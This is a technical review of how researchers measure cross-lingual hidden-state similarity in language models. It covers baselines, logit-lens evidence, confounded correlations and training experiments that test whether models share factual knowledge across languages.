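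Even with a good baseline, higher similarity between matched prompts than between mismatched ones shows only that the matched prompts share something the mismatched ones don't. If the mismatched prompts are chosen at random, the shared feature could be the kind of question, the country it mentions or the answer.

### Three kinds of pairs in KLAR

Wang and colleagues built KLAR, the 17-language dataset that the Canada question comes from, using an existing multilingual collection. They left out relations with several right answers (a country can border many others) and rewrote the prompts so that the answer always comes at the end. GPT-3.5 wrote the English templates and translated them. The 20 relations range in size from 35 entries for place of birth to 602 for official language.

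They tested LLaMA2-7B in 12 of the languages and BLOOM-560M in 7. English makes up 89.7% of LLaMA2's training data and 31.3% of BLOOM's. To find out what the middle-layer plateau near 0.8 comes from, Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of pairs, always across languages:

| Pair | Example | What the prompts have in common | Similarity falls in LLaMA2 | Similarity falls in BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
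| Same fact | Capital of Canada; capital of Canada | Template, relation, subject, object | From layer 28 | From layer 19 |
| Same relation, different object | Capital of Canada; capital of Spain | Template, relation | From layer 12 | From layer 15 |
| Different relation, different object | Capital of Canada; official language of Spain | Template | Around layer 9 | Around layer 9 |

Up to about layer 9, even prompts that share only a template are similar, so similarity can't show that the model has registered two prompts as the same kind of question. Between there and layer 12 in LLaMA2, or layer 15 in BLOOM, prompts about different relations are less similar, but prompts that share only a relation are still about as similar as matched prompts. For example, prompts for the capitals of Canada and Spain are about as similar as prompts for Canada's capital in two languages, so high similarity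 in these layers reflects the relation. The similarity of matched prompts depends on the particular fact only after these layers.

The baseline prompts have to use the same template as the matched prompts. In LLaMA2, for example, the colon at the end of the prompts raises early similarity in all three conditions, so it doesn't create a gap between them. If the baseline were ordinary text with varied endings, such as Schulte and Rügamer's Wikipedia prompts, the colon would raise similarity only for the matched pairs, and the resulting gap could be mistaken for shared knowledge. Chinese and Japanese use a different colon, so a single baseline for all languages would not work either.

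Wang and colleagues take the second split as the start of object extraction, the stage at which Ottawa enters the final-token state. Their three conditions can't establish this alone, because the prompts about Canada and Spain differ in subject as well as answer. A state that contained "capital" and "Canada" but not "Ottawa" would also move away from the corresponding state for Spain. The logit lens supports their interpretation, because the correct answer starts to rise in the rankings at about layer 12 in LLaMA2 and layer 15 in BLOOM, the same layers where the curves split.

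A fourth kind of pair, with different subjects but the same answer, could test it more directly. An example is the official language of Mexico and the official language of Spain. If such pairs stayed as similar as matched ones after layer 12, the answer would be the likely cause. If their similarity fell as it did for Canada and Spain, the likely cause would be the subject. The dataset has 602 official languages, so it should contain plenty of these pairs.

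### The right answer in the middle and the wrong one at the end

Wang and colleagues then examined questions that a model answered correctly in English but incorrectly in another language. On average, the correct answer rose in the logit-lens rankings through the middle layers, as it does when the model answers correctly. In the final layers, an incorrect answer in the target language ranked above it. For example, this happened when they asked LLaMA2 for the capital of West Germany in Chinese and for the capital of the Netherlands in Spanish.

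If the damage occurs in the last layers, skipping them should help. Wang and colleagues replaced them with a linear map from the final-token state $h_n$ at a late layer $n$ to the state $h_N$ after the last layer:

$$h_N \approx \beta W h_n + b$$

To find $W$ and $b$, they averaged first-order approximations of the skipped layers over 25 correctly answered questions per relation. This approximation tends to underestimate the size of the change, and the factor $\beta$ makes up for that. Each language has one map for all relations. The map starts from layer 30 of 32 in LLaMA2 and layer 21 of 24 in BLOOM, so it skips only the last two or three layers.

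The shortcut raised average accuracy from 71.47% to 76.08% in LLaMA2 and from 43.24% to 51.67% in BLOOM. Fine-tuning the models on the same number of examples gave 72.26% and 31.73%. The shortcut's gains are better evidence than the rankings that a model can retrieve a fact without expressing it. A fixed map's only information about a question comes from the hidden state it starts from. If it produces the right capital for many different countries, those states must have contained the answer or something very close to it.

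The gains are probably somewhat too high, though. Wang and colleagues chose the settings for each language to maximise accuracy, then reported results on all KLAR questions, and they don't mention a separate test set. BLOOM improved most on the question of which continent a place is on, from 18.73% to 55.73%. There are only a few continents, so the map may have partly learned which answers are common.

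Fixing failed translations cannot explain all of the gain, because English answers improved too, from 81.41% to 85.06% in LLaMA2 and from 46.81% to 58.24% in BLOOM. BLOOM gained more in English than in any other language. LLaMA2's results fit the translation explanation better, since its accuracy rose by about 7.5 points in Chinese and Japanese and by less than 4 in English.

At face value, the net gain is 16% of LLaMA2's errors and 15% of BLOOM's. Lu and colleagues' figure for a different model is fairly close, at 21.7%. These models probably do sometimes retrieve a fact and fail to express it, but it is much less certain that this explains most of their errors.

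The logit lens alone couldn't have settled even the first point. If "Ottawa" ranks first at a middle layer, later layers may use that state differently, and the final answer may not depend on it. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which uses the lens to study Japanese reasoning, therefore describes its readings as suggestive, not causal. The lens also scores single tokens, so it can rank only part of a name that spans several tokens.

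Failure to find an answer with the lens is also weak evidence. As one baseline, Wang and colleagues took the lens's top token at the layer where the shortcut starts and translated it into the target language. For LLaMA2's English prompts, which need no translation, this gave the correct answer 43.05% of the time, compared with 85.06% for the shortcut from the same layer. Multi-token answers may explain some of the difference, but the lens evidently missed much of what the states contained.

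The lens can still be useful. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) ran it alongside activation patching on the same prompts, and the two methods' results mostly agreed on where a model settles on an output language. The signal for English and Latin script appeared at layer 16, and the signal for Chinese characters and Cyrillic at layer 24. However, agreement on the output language doesn't guarantee agreement on which fact the model has retrieved.

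### A ratio for answers that are already in the prompt

*Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* builds the baseline into the measure itself. Let $E$ be the hidden states for the English questions and $X$ those for the same questions in language $x$. The normalised similarity ratio is

$$S(\text{en},x) = \frac{\text{mean cosine of matched pairs from } E \text{ and } X}{\text{mean cosine of different questions within } X}$$

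The questions come from XQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset with 1,190 items in 12 languages. The model gets an English passage and a question in another language, and must copy the answer from the passage. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ratio for the question's own tokens peaks about a third of the way through the network. The ratio for the last input token plateaus at about the halfway point, which the study links to a change from encoding the question to finding the answer.

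In the base model, the last-token ratio falls sharply in the final layers. Instruction training makes the drop much smaller, and turns it into a rise for languages written in the Latin alphabet. A late drop is expected in KLAR, where the answers are in different languages, but here the answer is always in English, so a late drop is more likely to indicate a problem.

The answer is already in the prompt, so these results are not evidence about facts stored in a model's parameters. The study uses this task to examine how models find information in a text without also testing their stored knowledge.

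The choice of denominator also affects what the ratio means. Two different questions in Chinese share a language and any Chinese instructions or worked examples, whereas a matched pair has one question in Chinese and one in English. Suppose the mean cosine is 0.72 for matched pairs, 0.80 for different questions in Chinese, and 0.60 for different questions across the two languages. Dividing by the Chinese mean gives a ratio of 0.9, which makes matched questions look less alike than unrelated ones, although they are well above the cross-language baseline. The denominator also sets the ratio's maximum, because a cosine can't exceed 1. The maximum is 1.25 when different questions in one language average 0.8, and 5 when they average 0.2.

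### The same 0.80 against two baselines

Suppose models P and Q both have a mean cosine of 0.80 for matched English and Chinese prompts at some middle layer. For mismatched English and Chinese prompts with the same template, the mean is 0.78 in P and 0.30 in Q.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mismatched pairs | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Matched divided by mismatched | 1.03 | 2.67 |
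| Difference divided by (1 − mismatched) | 0.09 | 0.71 |

In P, the cosine similarity for mismatched prompts would be nearly as high as the 0.80 for matched prompts, but in Q it would be less than half of that.

Whether P's difference of 0.02 is noise depends on how much individual pairs vary. If the cosines of matched and mismatched pairs follow independent normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, a matched pair in P has a higher cosine than a random mismatched pair about 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. With a standard deviation of 0.005, this rises to 99.8%. The means are identical in the two cases, so a similarity curve without any measure of spread would look the same in both.

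Q's large difference doesn't show retrieval either, because both baselines could come from one model at one layer. Suppose Q averages 0.30 for prompts with different relations, such as Canada's capital and Spain's official language, and 0.78 for prompts with the same relation, such as Canada's capital and Spain's capital. This is roughly the situation in KLAR just after the first split. A researcher who used only the 0.30 baseline might conclude that Q had found Ottawa in both languages, even though 0.48 of the 0.50 difference arises because both prompts ask for a capital.

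## Does higher similarity go with more correct answers?

If a high cosine between matched prompts meant that a model had retrieved the fact, the model should answer questions with high cosines correctly more often than questions with low ones. Most studies compare larger groups, such as languages or kinds of task, rather than individual questions. Similarity and performance often rise together across these groups, but that could happen even if the cosine for a particular question were unrelated to whether the model answers it correctly.

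### Recalling facts and reasoning without them

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, divide reasoning tasks into knowledge retrieval, which requires facts from training, and knowledge-free reasoning, which uses only what the prompt supplies, such as two numbers to add. They fine-tuned models in English and tested how much of each ability carried over to nine other languages. Their transfer ratio measures this and corrects for lucky guesses. If $p$ is the share of the correctly answered English questions that the model also gets right in another language, and $g$ is the accuracy of random guessing, then

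$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{p - g}{1 - g}$$

If a model answers 150 yes-no questions correctly in English and 120 of those correctly in Chinese too, the share that carries over is 0.8. Guessing would give 0.5, so the transfer ratio is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

One of their datasets, StrategyQA, pairs yes-no questions, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, with facts that help to answer them. In all four models and every target language, the ratio was higher when the prompt included the facts. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the ratio fell as the prompt included fewer facts. Because the questions stayed the same, this is good evidence that having to recall facts hinders transfer. On a synthetic dataset of arithmetic, word-list and logic puzzles that require no outside facts, the ratio often exceeded 90% for seven of the nine languages.

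Hu and colleagues then examined the hidden states of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. For each question $x$, they took the final-token state in ten languages at each of the model's $N$ layers, and averaged the cosines over all layers and all 45 pairs of languages:

$$\text{CS}(x) = \frac{1}{45N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\sum_{a<b} \cos\!\left(h_n^a(x),\, h_n^b(x)\right)$$

Average similarity over 100 questions from each dataset was significantly higher for the knowledge-free tasks than for three sets of factual questions, both before and after fine-tuning. The gap was widest in layers 6 to 25. Fine-tuning on knowledge-free tasks raised their similarity, but fine-tuning on factual questions didn't significantly raise theirs and sometimes lowered it. The model also activated more of the same neurons across languages on the knowledge-free tasks.

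Similarity and transfer were therefore both lower for tasks that require recall. But this compares kinds of task, so we can't tell from it whether the model answered factual questions correctly in more languages when their cosines were higher.

### Does lower similarity mean separate storage?

Hu and colleagues hypothesise that the model stores knowledge separately for each language but reasons with neurons that the languages share. They acknowledge that their evidence consists of overall averages and that they haven't identified the neurons that store particular facts. Wang and colleagues interpret their own similarity curves as a sign of a concept space common to all languages.

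The tasks also differ in format. Each prompt in the synthetic dataset has the same instructions and four lettered options. For the hidden-state analysis, Hu and colleagues added "Which option should I choose?" in the language of the prompt. The factual questions, such as who sings "I Hear You Knocking But You Can't Come In", vary much more in wording.

All the prompts end in a question mark, so the last token itself doesn't favour either kind of task. But the state at the question mark also depends on the words before it. In the synthetic dataset, those words are the same for every question in a language, and the model only has to choose a letter from A to D. If the model represented nothing except "choose one of four letters", its states could still be similar in all ten languages. Wang and colleagues showed with their prompt pairs that a shared template alone can make states similar in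 the early layers.

A baseline of mismatched pairs would show how much of the similarity comes from the format. Suppose matched puzzles average 0.80 and mismatched puzzles 0.75, while matched factual questions average 0.65 and mismatched ones 0.45 (these numbers are invented). The puzzles have higher raw similarity, but the gap between matched and mismatched pairs is larger for the factual questions, at 0.20 against 0.05. One could also put the factual questions into the same multiple-choice template, or compare StrategyQA prompts with and without the supporting facts.

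Even if the gap remained after these checks, it wouldn't show that the model stores the fact separately for each language. A model could store Canada's capital once but fail to retrieve it when given the Chinese name for Canada. The neuron comparison doesn't rule this out, because Hu and colleagues counted active neurons at the last token of the prompt. According to Meng and colleagues, the MLPs recall a fact earlier, at the last token of the subject, so the count may have missed the neurons that store it.

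### Correlations between languages

In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in the prompt. They tested six small models on seven tasks in up to 18 languages, giving each model four worked examples in one language and a question in another. To measure how well two languages were aligned in a model, they averaged the last-layer hidden states over the tokens of each sentence, then computed CKA between the averages for a set of sentences and those for their translations.

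Across language pairs, alignment correlated with performance much more strongly than linguistic similarity did, though the strength of the correlation depended on the task and model. But CKA is symmetric, so English examples with a Telugu question have the same alignment score as Telugu examples with an English question, even though models generally do better on English questions. If languages that models handle well are also better aligned with the others, the language of the question could explain much of the correlation.

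Another result from Philippy and colleagues suggests that the question's language strongly affects performance. They gave each language a donor score, the average performance on questions in other languages when it supplied the examples, and a recipient score, the average performance on its own questions when the examples were in other languages. The two scores had a correlation of −0.932, from which they conclude that strong recipients tend to be weak donors.

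However, a strong negative correlation would appear even if the language of the examples made no difference. Suppose performance on questions in language $L$ is always $T(L)$, and let $S$ be the sum of these values over all $n$ languages. Then

$$\text{recipient}(L) = T(L), \qquad \text{donor}(L) = \frac{S - T(L)}{n-1}$$

The donor score leaves out the language's own questions, so a language with easy questions gets a lower donor score than one with hard questions. The correlation between how easy a language's questions are and its donor score is exactly −1. To test whether alignment matters beyond this effect, one could subtract the average performance for each question language before computing the correlation with CKA.

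*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) compares the cosine similarity of final-token states for translated sentences with that for mismatched sentences. In two Qwen3 models, similarity relative to this baseline was higher for pairs of languages that produced more similar answers. But similar answers aren't necessarily correct, since a model can make the same mistakes in both languages. According to the paper, the results also can't establish causality.

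The relation doesn't hold for every task. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that for LaBSE, an encoder that turns sentences into vectors, cosine similarity correlates strongly with performance on SIB-200, which involves sorting texts by topic. On INCLUDE, a set of exam questions, the correlations were −0.041, 0.005 and −0.021. An encoder is a poor substitute for a model that recalls and writes an answer, but the difference between the tasks is plausible. Two vectors that both represent a text's topic may be enough to classify it, whereas an exam question usually requires more than recognising the topic.

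### How a pooled correlation can mislead

Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions in each of two languages, X and Y, and we compute the cosine between each question and its English version. The cosines average 0.85 in X and 0.60 in Y, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both. Within each language, correct and incorrect answers have the same distribution of cosines.

| | Accuracy | Mean cosine, correct answers | Mean cosine, wrong answers |
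|---|---|---|---|
| Language X | 80% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Language Y | 30% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 55% | 0.78 | 0.66 |

When we pool the 200 questions, the mean cosine is 0.126 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones (0.782 against 0.656), and the correlation between cosine and correctness is about 0.47. The gap and the correlation arise because 80 of the 110 correct answers come from X and 70 of the 90 wrong ones come from Y.

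Using a cosine cutoff of 0.725 to predict which answers are correct would be right for about 75% of the answers, compared with 55% for predicting that every answer is correct. But the cutoff only separates X from Y. Among questions in X, the chance of a correct answer is 80% whether the cosine is 0.80 or 0.90.

Averaging by language doesn't help, because two languages give only two points, which always lie on a straight line and here have a correlation of 1. With more languages, a perfect correlation is no longer guaranteed, but the correlation can still come entirely from differences between the languages' averages. Subtracting each language's mean cosine from its cosines, and its accuracy from its results (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), removes those differences. In this example, the correlation then falls to 0.

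### Correct and incorrect answers in the same language

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* uses 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and compares the hidden states for each language with those for English at several points in the model's written reasoning. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of ten attempts is correct.

In German, similarity to English was almost the same for solved and unsolved problems, although a small gap opened as the reasoning went on. In Thai, similarity was higher for solved problems than for unsolved ones. In Swahili, it was low for both. The study takes the Thai result as a sign that the model's internal reasoning converges on an English-like path mainly when it succeeds. The model may also have misunderstood some Thai problems, which would lower both similarity and the chance of a correct answer.

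Across languages, too, higher similarity doesn't always go with higher accuracy. Hidden states for Japanese were less similar to those for English than the states for high-resource languages, a group that includes French. Yet the 32-billion-parameter model did about equally well in Japanese and French, with accuracies of 0.63 and 0.64 when averaged across tests that showed it different amounts of its reasoning. These results concern calculation, and a model can recall a fact without a comparable chain of steps.

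*Under the Shadow of Babel*, a study of causal reasoning in English and Chinese, can't test whether similarity predicts correct answers. Its 400 items are short causal chains, such as a toaster heating, bread toasting and an aroma spreading, each followed by a question about the final result. The paper's cosine curves include an item only if the model answered both the English and Chinese versions correctly. Similarity between the two versions is high in the last layers for these items, but it might have been just as high for items the model got wrong in either language.

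The missing comparison would have been possible. The main model answered 91.0% of the English items and 91.2% of the Chinese items correctly, so between 36 and 71 of the 400 pairs had at least one wrong answer and must be missing from the English-Chinese curve. Including them would still provide little evidence about stored facts, because the chain in the prompt already contains the answer.

The most direct test would correlate each question's cosine with whether the model answered it correctly, using factual questions in one language. None of these studies reports that correlation for a language model's recall of facts. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it uses a different cosine. It tests whether the hidden state for an English prompt can predict errors on the same KLAR question in another language, without running the translated prompt.

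For each fact, they took the English hidden state and subtracted the average state for similar prompts, which gave a vector $a$. For each language, they collected hidden states from ordinary text and found a set of $k$ directions, $b_1$ to $b_k$, at right angles to one another, that captured most of the variation. Since the directions are at right angles, their measure of interference reduces to

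$$\text{CI} = \frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{j=1}^{k} |\cos(a, b_j)|$$

The hypothesis is that a fact is harder to combine with a language if the two occupy overlapping directions. Lu and colleagues considered only facts that the model knew in English, so that errors would not simply reflect missing knowledge. Within every language, Llama-3.2-3B made more errors when the overlap was greater, and the overlap score predicted errors better than the baseline. Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results, except for Chinese in the Qwen model.

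Each comparison stays within one language, so differences in training data between languages can't explain the result, but the kind of fact still might. In most languages, interference also predicted average accuracy for whole categories, such as national capitals, so some of its success on individual questions may come from distinguishing easy categories from hard ones. Higher absolute cosines went with more errors in this study. That doesn't conflict with a positive relation for matched prompts, because the cosine here is between a fact and a language, but it shows that the meaning of "more similar" depends on which vectors are being compared.

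### Similar states behind right and wrong answers

A model that answers incorrectly may still have recalled an association from its training data. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training data. That association can lead a model to say correctly that he studied in Chicago, or incorrectly that he was born there.

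LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 3,506 of 12,293 factual questions in English. To sort the wrong answers, the researchers blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classified the error as an associated hallucination, one that relies on what the model has learned about the subject. They classified 1,406 errors as associated and the other 7,381 as unassociated.

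Cheang and colleagues then computed the cosine similarity between the final-token states of different prompts within each group. In early layers it was about 0.9 for all three groups. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations. So at layer 25, similarity was highest when the model relied least on knowledge of the subject. Their explanation is that information about the subject pushes the states of different prompts apart, and without it the states mostly reflect the template the prompts share.

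The baseline should therefore use subjects that are about as well known as those in the matched pairs. Suppose the same values held across languages, and a researcher compared matched questions about obscure people with mismatched questions about famous ones. The matched pairs might have a cosine of 0.5 and the mismatched pairs 0.2. This difference would not be enough to show shared recall, because the model recalls little about any of the obscure people, and mismatched questions about them might also have a cosine of 0.5.

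Two separate clusters could be equally spread out, so the similar cosines of correct answers and associated hallucinations don't by themselves show that the two groups overlap. Classifiers that Cheang and colleagues trained on last-layer final-token states provide better evidence. They distinguished unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated ones with an AUROC of only 0.69. In Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. The hidden states evidently contain some information about whether an associated answer is correct, but much less than about whether the model is using knowledge of the subject.

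Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the overlap follows from how they sorted the errors, because an error counted as an associated hallucination only if it depended strongly on attention to the subject. But when they instead corrupted the hidden states at the subject or the last token, this again had similar effects on correct answers and associated hallucinations.

They didn't compare languages. But if Obama's association with Chicago misled a model in both English and Chinese, a matched pair about his birthplace could have a high cosine and two wrong answers. Anyone who treated the cosine as a sign of retrieval would then mistake recall of that association for recall of his birthplace.

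### Common causes and how to adjust for them

The most obvious common cause is the amount of training data, since a language with more of it may have both hidden states closer to those of English and more correct answers. Arabic and Hebrew each make up less than 0.005% of LLaMA2's training data, and Hu and colleagues found unusually poor transfer to both, even for knowledge-free tasks. Models with additional training in these languages did much better. Comparing questions within one language removes such differences between languages.

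Script can also affect both similarity and accuracy. "Ottawa" is spelled the same in English and German, so the two answers can share tokens. This may bring the hidden states closer together in the late layers, and a model that knows the English answer can output the same word in German. The Japanese name requires different tokens. Researchers could restrict the comparison to answers with different spellings, or compare languages that use the same script.

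Within a language, the popularity of the subject is an important common cause of high similarity and correct answers. When Cheang and colleagues estimated popularity from Wikipedia page views, the share of correct answers rose from 5% for the least popular subjects to 52% for the most popular. A model may have read about Canada's capital many times in both English and Chinese and learned it separately in each. Questions about Canada could then have high cosine similarity and correct answers even if the two languages shared no stored fact. Questions about some relations are also easier to answer than others.

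To adjust for several of these causes at once, a researcher could ask every question $q$ in every language $\ell$, compute its cosine with the English version, $c_{q\ell}$, and fit a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct}_{q\ell})}{1 - P(\text{correct}_{q\ell})} = \alpha_\ell + \gamma_q + \beta\, c_{q\ell}$$

Here $\alpha_\ell$ accounts for how well the model does in a language overall, and $\gamma_q$ for how easy a question is across languages. $\beta$ then measures whether the model is more likely to answer a question correctly in languages where the question's cosine is higher than expected from the averages for that language and that question. In the example with X and Y, $\beta$ would be about 0 if the questions were equally difficult.

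Only questions that the model answers correctly in some languages and incorrectly in others provide information about $\beta$, because $\gamma_q$ can completely explain a question with the same result in every language. The regression also doesn't account for causes specific to one question in one language. For example, a small Japanese town may be well known in Japanese text and almost absent from Swahili text. Adding page views from each language's own Wikipedia to the regression would help account for this.

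Adjusting for the model's confidence in its answer could remove some of the effect that $\beta$ should measure, because that confidence may partly result from having retrieved something. Confidence also wouldn't reliably separate correct answers from associated hallucinations, since Cheang and colleagues found that the model concentrated its output probabilities on a few tokens in both cases.

A positive $\beta$ could also mean that similarity reflects agreement between the two answers, whether or not they are correct. To check this, researchers could compare pairs where the model gives the right answer in both languages with pairs where it gives the same wrong answer in both, such as Toronto for Canada's capital. If the cosines are equally high in both groups, high similarity indicates that the model will give the same answer in both languages, but not that the answer is correct.

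## Training experiments that vary alignment or exposure to facts

A regression can adjust only for causes that someone has measured, and it is rarely practical to count how often a large model's training data mentions Canada's capital in each language. Researchers who train their own models can set that number. They can also change how similar two languages' vectors are, then test whether the model recalls in one language a fact it learned in the other.

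### What an exposure in another language is worth

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts with the help of language models, such as that Arqous is a spice made from celery stalks. They mixed short texts about these facts into the training data of new bilingual models with 360 million or 7 billion parameters. Half of the training tokens were English, and the other half were Arabic or, in some runs, Russian. The Arabic texts spelled the invented names in Arabic script, so the two versions of a name shared no tokens.

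The facts formed 16 groups of 128, one for each combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in the first language with the same four numbers in the second. After training, Gaber and colleagues tested every fact with five multiple-choice questions per language and fitted a linear regression. For a fact $f$ and accuracy in English,

$$\text{acc}_{\text{en}}(f) = \alpha + \beta_{\text{en}} N_{\text{en}}(f) + \beta_{\text{ar}} N_{\text{ar}}(f) + \varepsilon$$

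Here $N_{\text{en}}$ and $N_{\text{ar}}$ are the numbers of exposures in the two languages, and each $\beta$ is the accuracy gained per exposure. The cross-lingual equivalence score expresses one as a percentage of the other:

$$\text{score}_{\text{ar}\to\text{en}} = 100 \times \frac{\beta_{\text{ar}}}{\beta_{\text{en}}}$$

A score of 100% would mean that reading a fact in Arabic helps the model answer in English as much as reading it in English does. In an ordinary run of the smaller model, the fitted gain was 49 percentage points from 1,000 English exposures and 0.3 points from 1,000 Arabic exposures, so the score was 0.64%. The average over both directions was 0.9%. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.9%, and the smaller model scored 1.9% with English and Russian.

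Gaber and colleagues then added an alignment loss, a second training objective that rewarded the model for giving similar hidden states at layer 4 to corresponding English and Arabic passages. The best of eight settings scored 2.5%, which is within the ordinary model's 95% interval of −5.5% to 7.4%. Each setting also had only one training run, so there is no good evidence that the loss helped.

This is a failure of one alignment method, though, and not necessarily of similarity itself. The passages came from matching positions in a document and its machine translation, so they were only roughly equivalent, and none contained the invented facts. Gaber and colleagues report the equivalence scores for these models but not how similar the hidden states became.

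### Two copies of English

English and Arabic differ in grammar, script and vocabulary, any of which could hinder transfer. Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English to isolate the effect of separate tokens. The copies were identical except that each token had a different number in the second, and the models started with no information about which tokens matched.

| Training condition, 360M model | Equivalence score |
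|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic with the alignment loss | 2.5% |
| Two copies of English, separate tokens | −2.6% |
| Two copies, 20% of each embedding tied | 8.6% |
| Two copies, 50% of each embedding tied | 82.7% |
| Two copies, 90% of each embedding tied | 95.8% |
| Two copies, identical embeddings at the start only | 78.6% |

A slightly negative score is noise around zero. The larger model scored no better, at −1.5%, and the smaller model scored −0.1% even when it was trained on the same documents in both copies. So separate tokens were enough to prevent transfer, even between two languages with identical grammar and meanings.

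In the tied conditions, a token and its counterpart had to share the values of some embedding coordinates throughout training. If the remaining coordinates are unrelated and all coordinates are about equally large, the cosine between the two embeddings is roughly the tied fraction. Raising that fraction from 20% to 50% would then raise the cosine from about 0.2 to about 0.5, while the score rose from 8.6% to 82.7%. The same increase in cosine could therefore accompany a large or a small gain in transfer, depending on the starting cosine.

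Tying all tokens partially is also very different from sharing a few completely. When the two copies shared only the 2% most frequent tokens, the score was already 59.9%. The mean cosine over the vocabulary would have been about 0.02 if the other tokens had stayed unaligned, though training may well have aligned some of them. An average that weights rare and frequent tokens equally could miss most of what matters for transfer.

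The tokens must also have the same meaning in both languages. In another experiment, Gaber and colleagues replaced Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar, and the score rose to 12.6%. It was 3.0% when they shuffled the dictionary and −0.3% when they wrote the Arabic words in Latin letters.

The sizes of these scores depend on the linear regression, but accuracy rises fastest over the first few hundred exposures. An alternative formula that accounts for this lowers the score for identical starting embeddings from 78.6% to 45.1% and the score for dictionary replacement from 12.6% to 0.49%. The two formulas rank the conditions in mostly the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

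### Similar geometry, different directions

Gaber and colleagues compared the embeddings of the two English copies to see what the models had learned about matching tokens. They first subtracted each copy's mean embedding, then rescaled every measure so that 0 is the level expected from random matching. For "cosine after mapping", they fitted a linear map from one copy to the other on 80% of the tokens and computed cosines on the remaining 20%.

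| Two copies of English, 360M model | Equivalence score | Matched cosine | CKA | Cosine after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tokens | −2.6% | 0.012 | 0.682 | 0.560 |
| Separate tokens, heavily mixed text | 71.8% | 0.691 | 0.841 | 0.755 |
| Identical embeddings at the start | 78.6% | 0.939 | 0.957 | 0.960 |

In the ordinary model, a token such as "spice" has similar relations to other tokens in both copies, but its two embeddings point in unrelated directions. CKA is therefore fairly high, while the cosine similarity between matched embeddings is close to zero. A single linear map recovers much of the correspondence between the copies, including for tokens not used to fit it.

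The two models that transferred facts have much higher matched cosines, while their CKA scores rise less from an already high starting point. One of them was trained on code-switched text, in which words from the two copies appear in the same sentence. The comparison suggests that transfer depends on direct correspondence between tokens and that similar geometry alone isn't enough.

These cosines compare token embeddings, not the hidden states of two factual prompts, and the table covers only three models. Even among those three, cosine doesn't correspond closely to transfer, since raising it from 0.691 to 0.939 went with a score increase of less than seven points.

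### When tasks determine which number is which

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, measured hidden states in a much simpler setting. They trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 112. Each model learned the same problems in two artificial languages, each with its own token for every number. Riemenschneider and Frank trained on 30% of the number pairs and kept only models that solved at least 98% of the rest in every task and language.

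Riemenschneider and Frank's measurement resembles the final-token comparisons in language models. For each answer in each language, they averaged the hidden states at the equals sign over all problems with that answer and subtracted that language's mean state. They then computed the cosine between the two languages. The mean cosine between matching answers was 0.015 in 20 models trained on addition alone and 0.843 in 20 models that also learned to choose the larger of two numbers.

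The addition models were nearly perfect in both languages, so a cosine near zero is not evidence that a model lacks an ability in either one. It also doesn't mean that the languages use separate parts of the network. The answer states of both languages varied along nearly the same eight or so directions, but the models represented matching numbers differently within them. The overlap between the two sets of directions was 0.944, compared with 0.211 for random sets. Removing one language's eight directions from the hidden states in the other reduced accuracy by 98.9 percentage points.

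This can happen because addition doesn't determine which tokens match. Suppose we double every number in the second language. The problem 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14, which is also correct, and because the numbers wrap around at 113, no two numbers give the same result when doubled. Based on the addition problems alone, a token in the second language could match 3 or 6 in the first equally well.

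Riemenschneider and Frank worked out every relabelling that preserves addition. If $\sigma$ relabels the numbers being added and $\tau$ relabels the answers, then

$$\sigma(x) = kx + \delta, \qquad \tau(x) = kx + 2\delta \pmod{113}$$

where $k$ is any number except 0 and $\delta$ is any number. That allows 112 × 113 = 12,656 relabellings, and for every answer there are some that move it.

In subtraction, the offset cancels:

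$$(ka + \delta) - (kb + \delta) = k(a - b)$$

The answer 0 now always keeps its label, because any number minus itself is 0, but the labels of the other answers can still change. Adding the task of choosing the larger number fixes those too, because only the original labels satisfy both addition and this task. For example, doubling turns 56 into 112 and 57 into 1, since 114 wraps around to 1. The larger of 56 and 57 is 57, which should become 1, but the larger of 112 and 1 is 112.

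To test transfer, Riemenschneider and Frank trained a classifier on top of each model to recognise whether an answer was 0, using problems in one language only, and then tested it in the other language. They did the same for the answer 1. Chance is 50%, and these results are for models whose parameters could change while the classifier was learning:

| Original training tasks | Answers with a fixed label | Cosine for answer 0 | Mean cosine for other answers | Transfer, "Is it 0?" | Transfer, "Is it 1?" |
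|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | None | 0.05 | 0.02 | 49% | 49% |
| Addition and subtraction | 0 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 81% | 52% |
| Addition and larger number | All | 0.88 | 0.84 | 78% | 77% |

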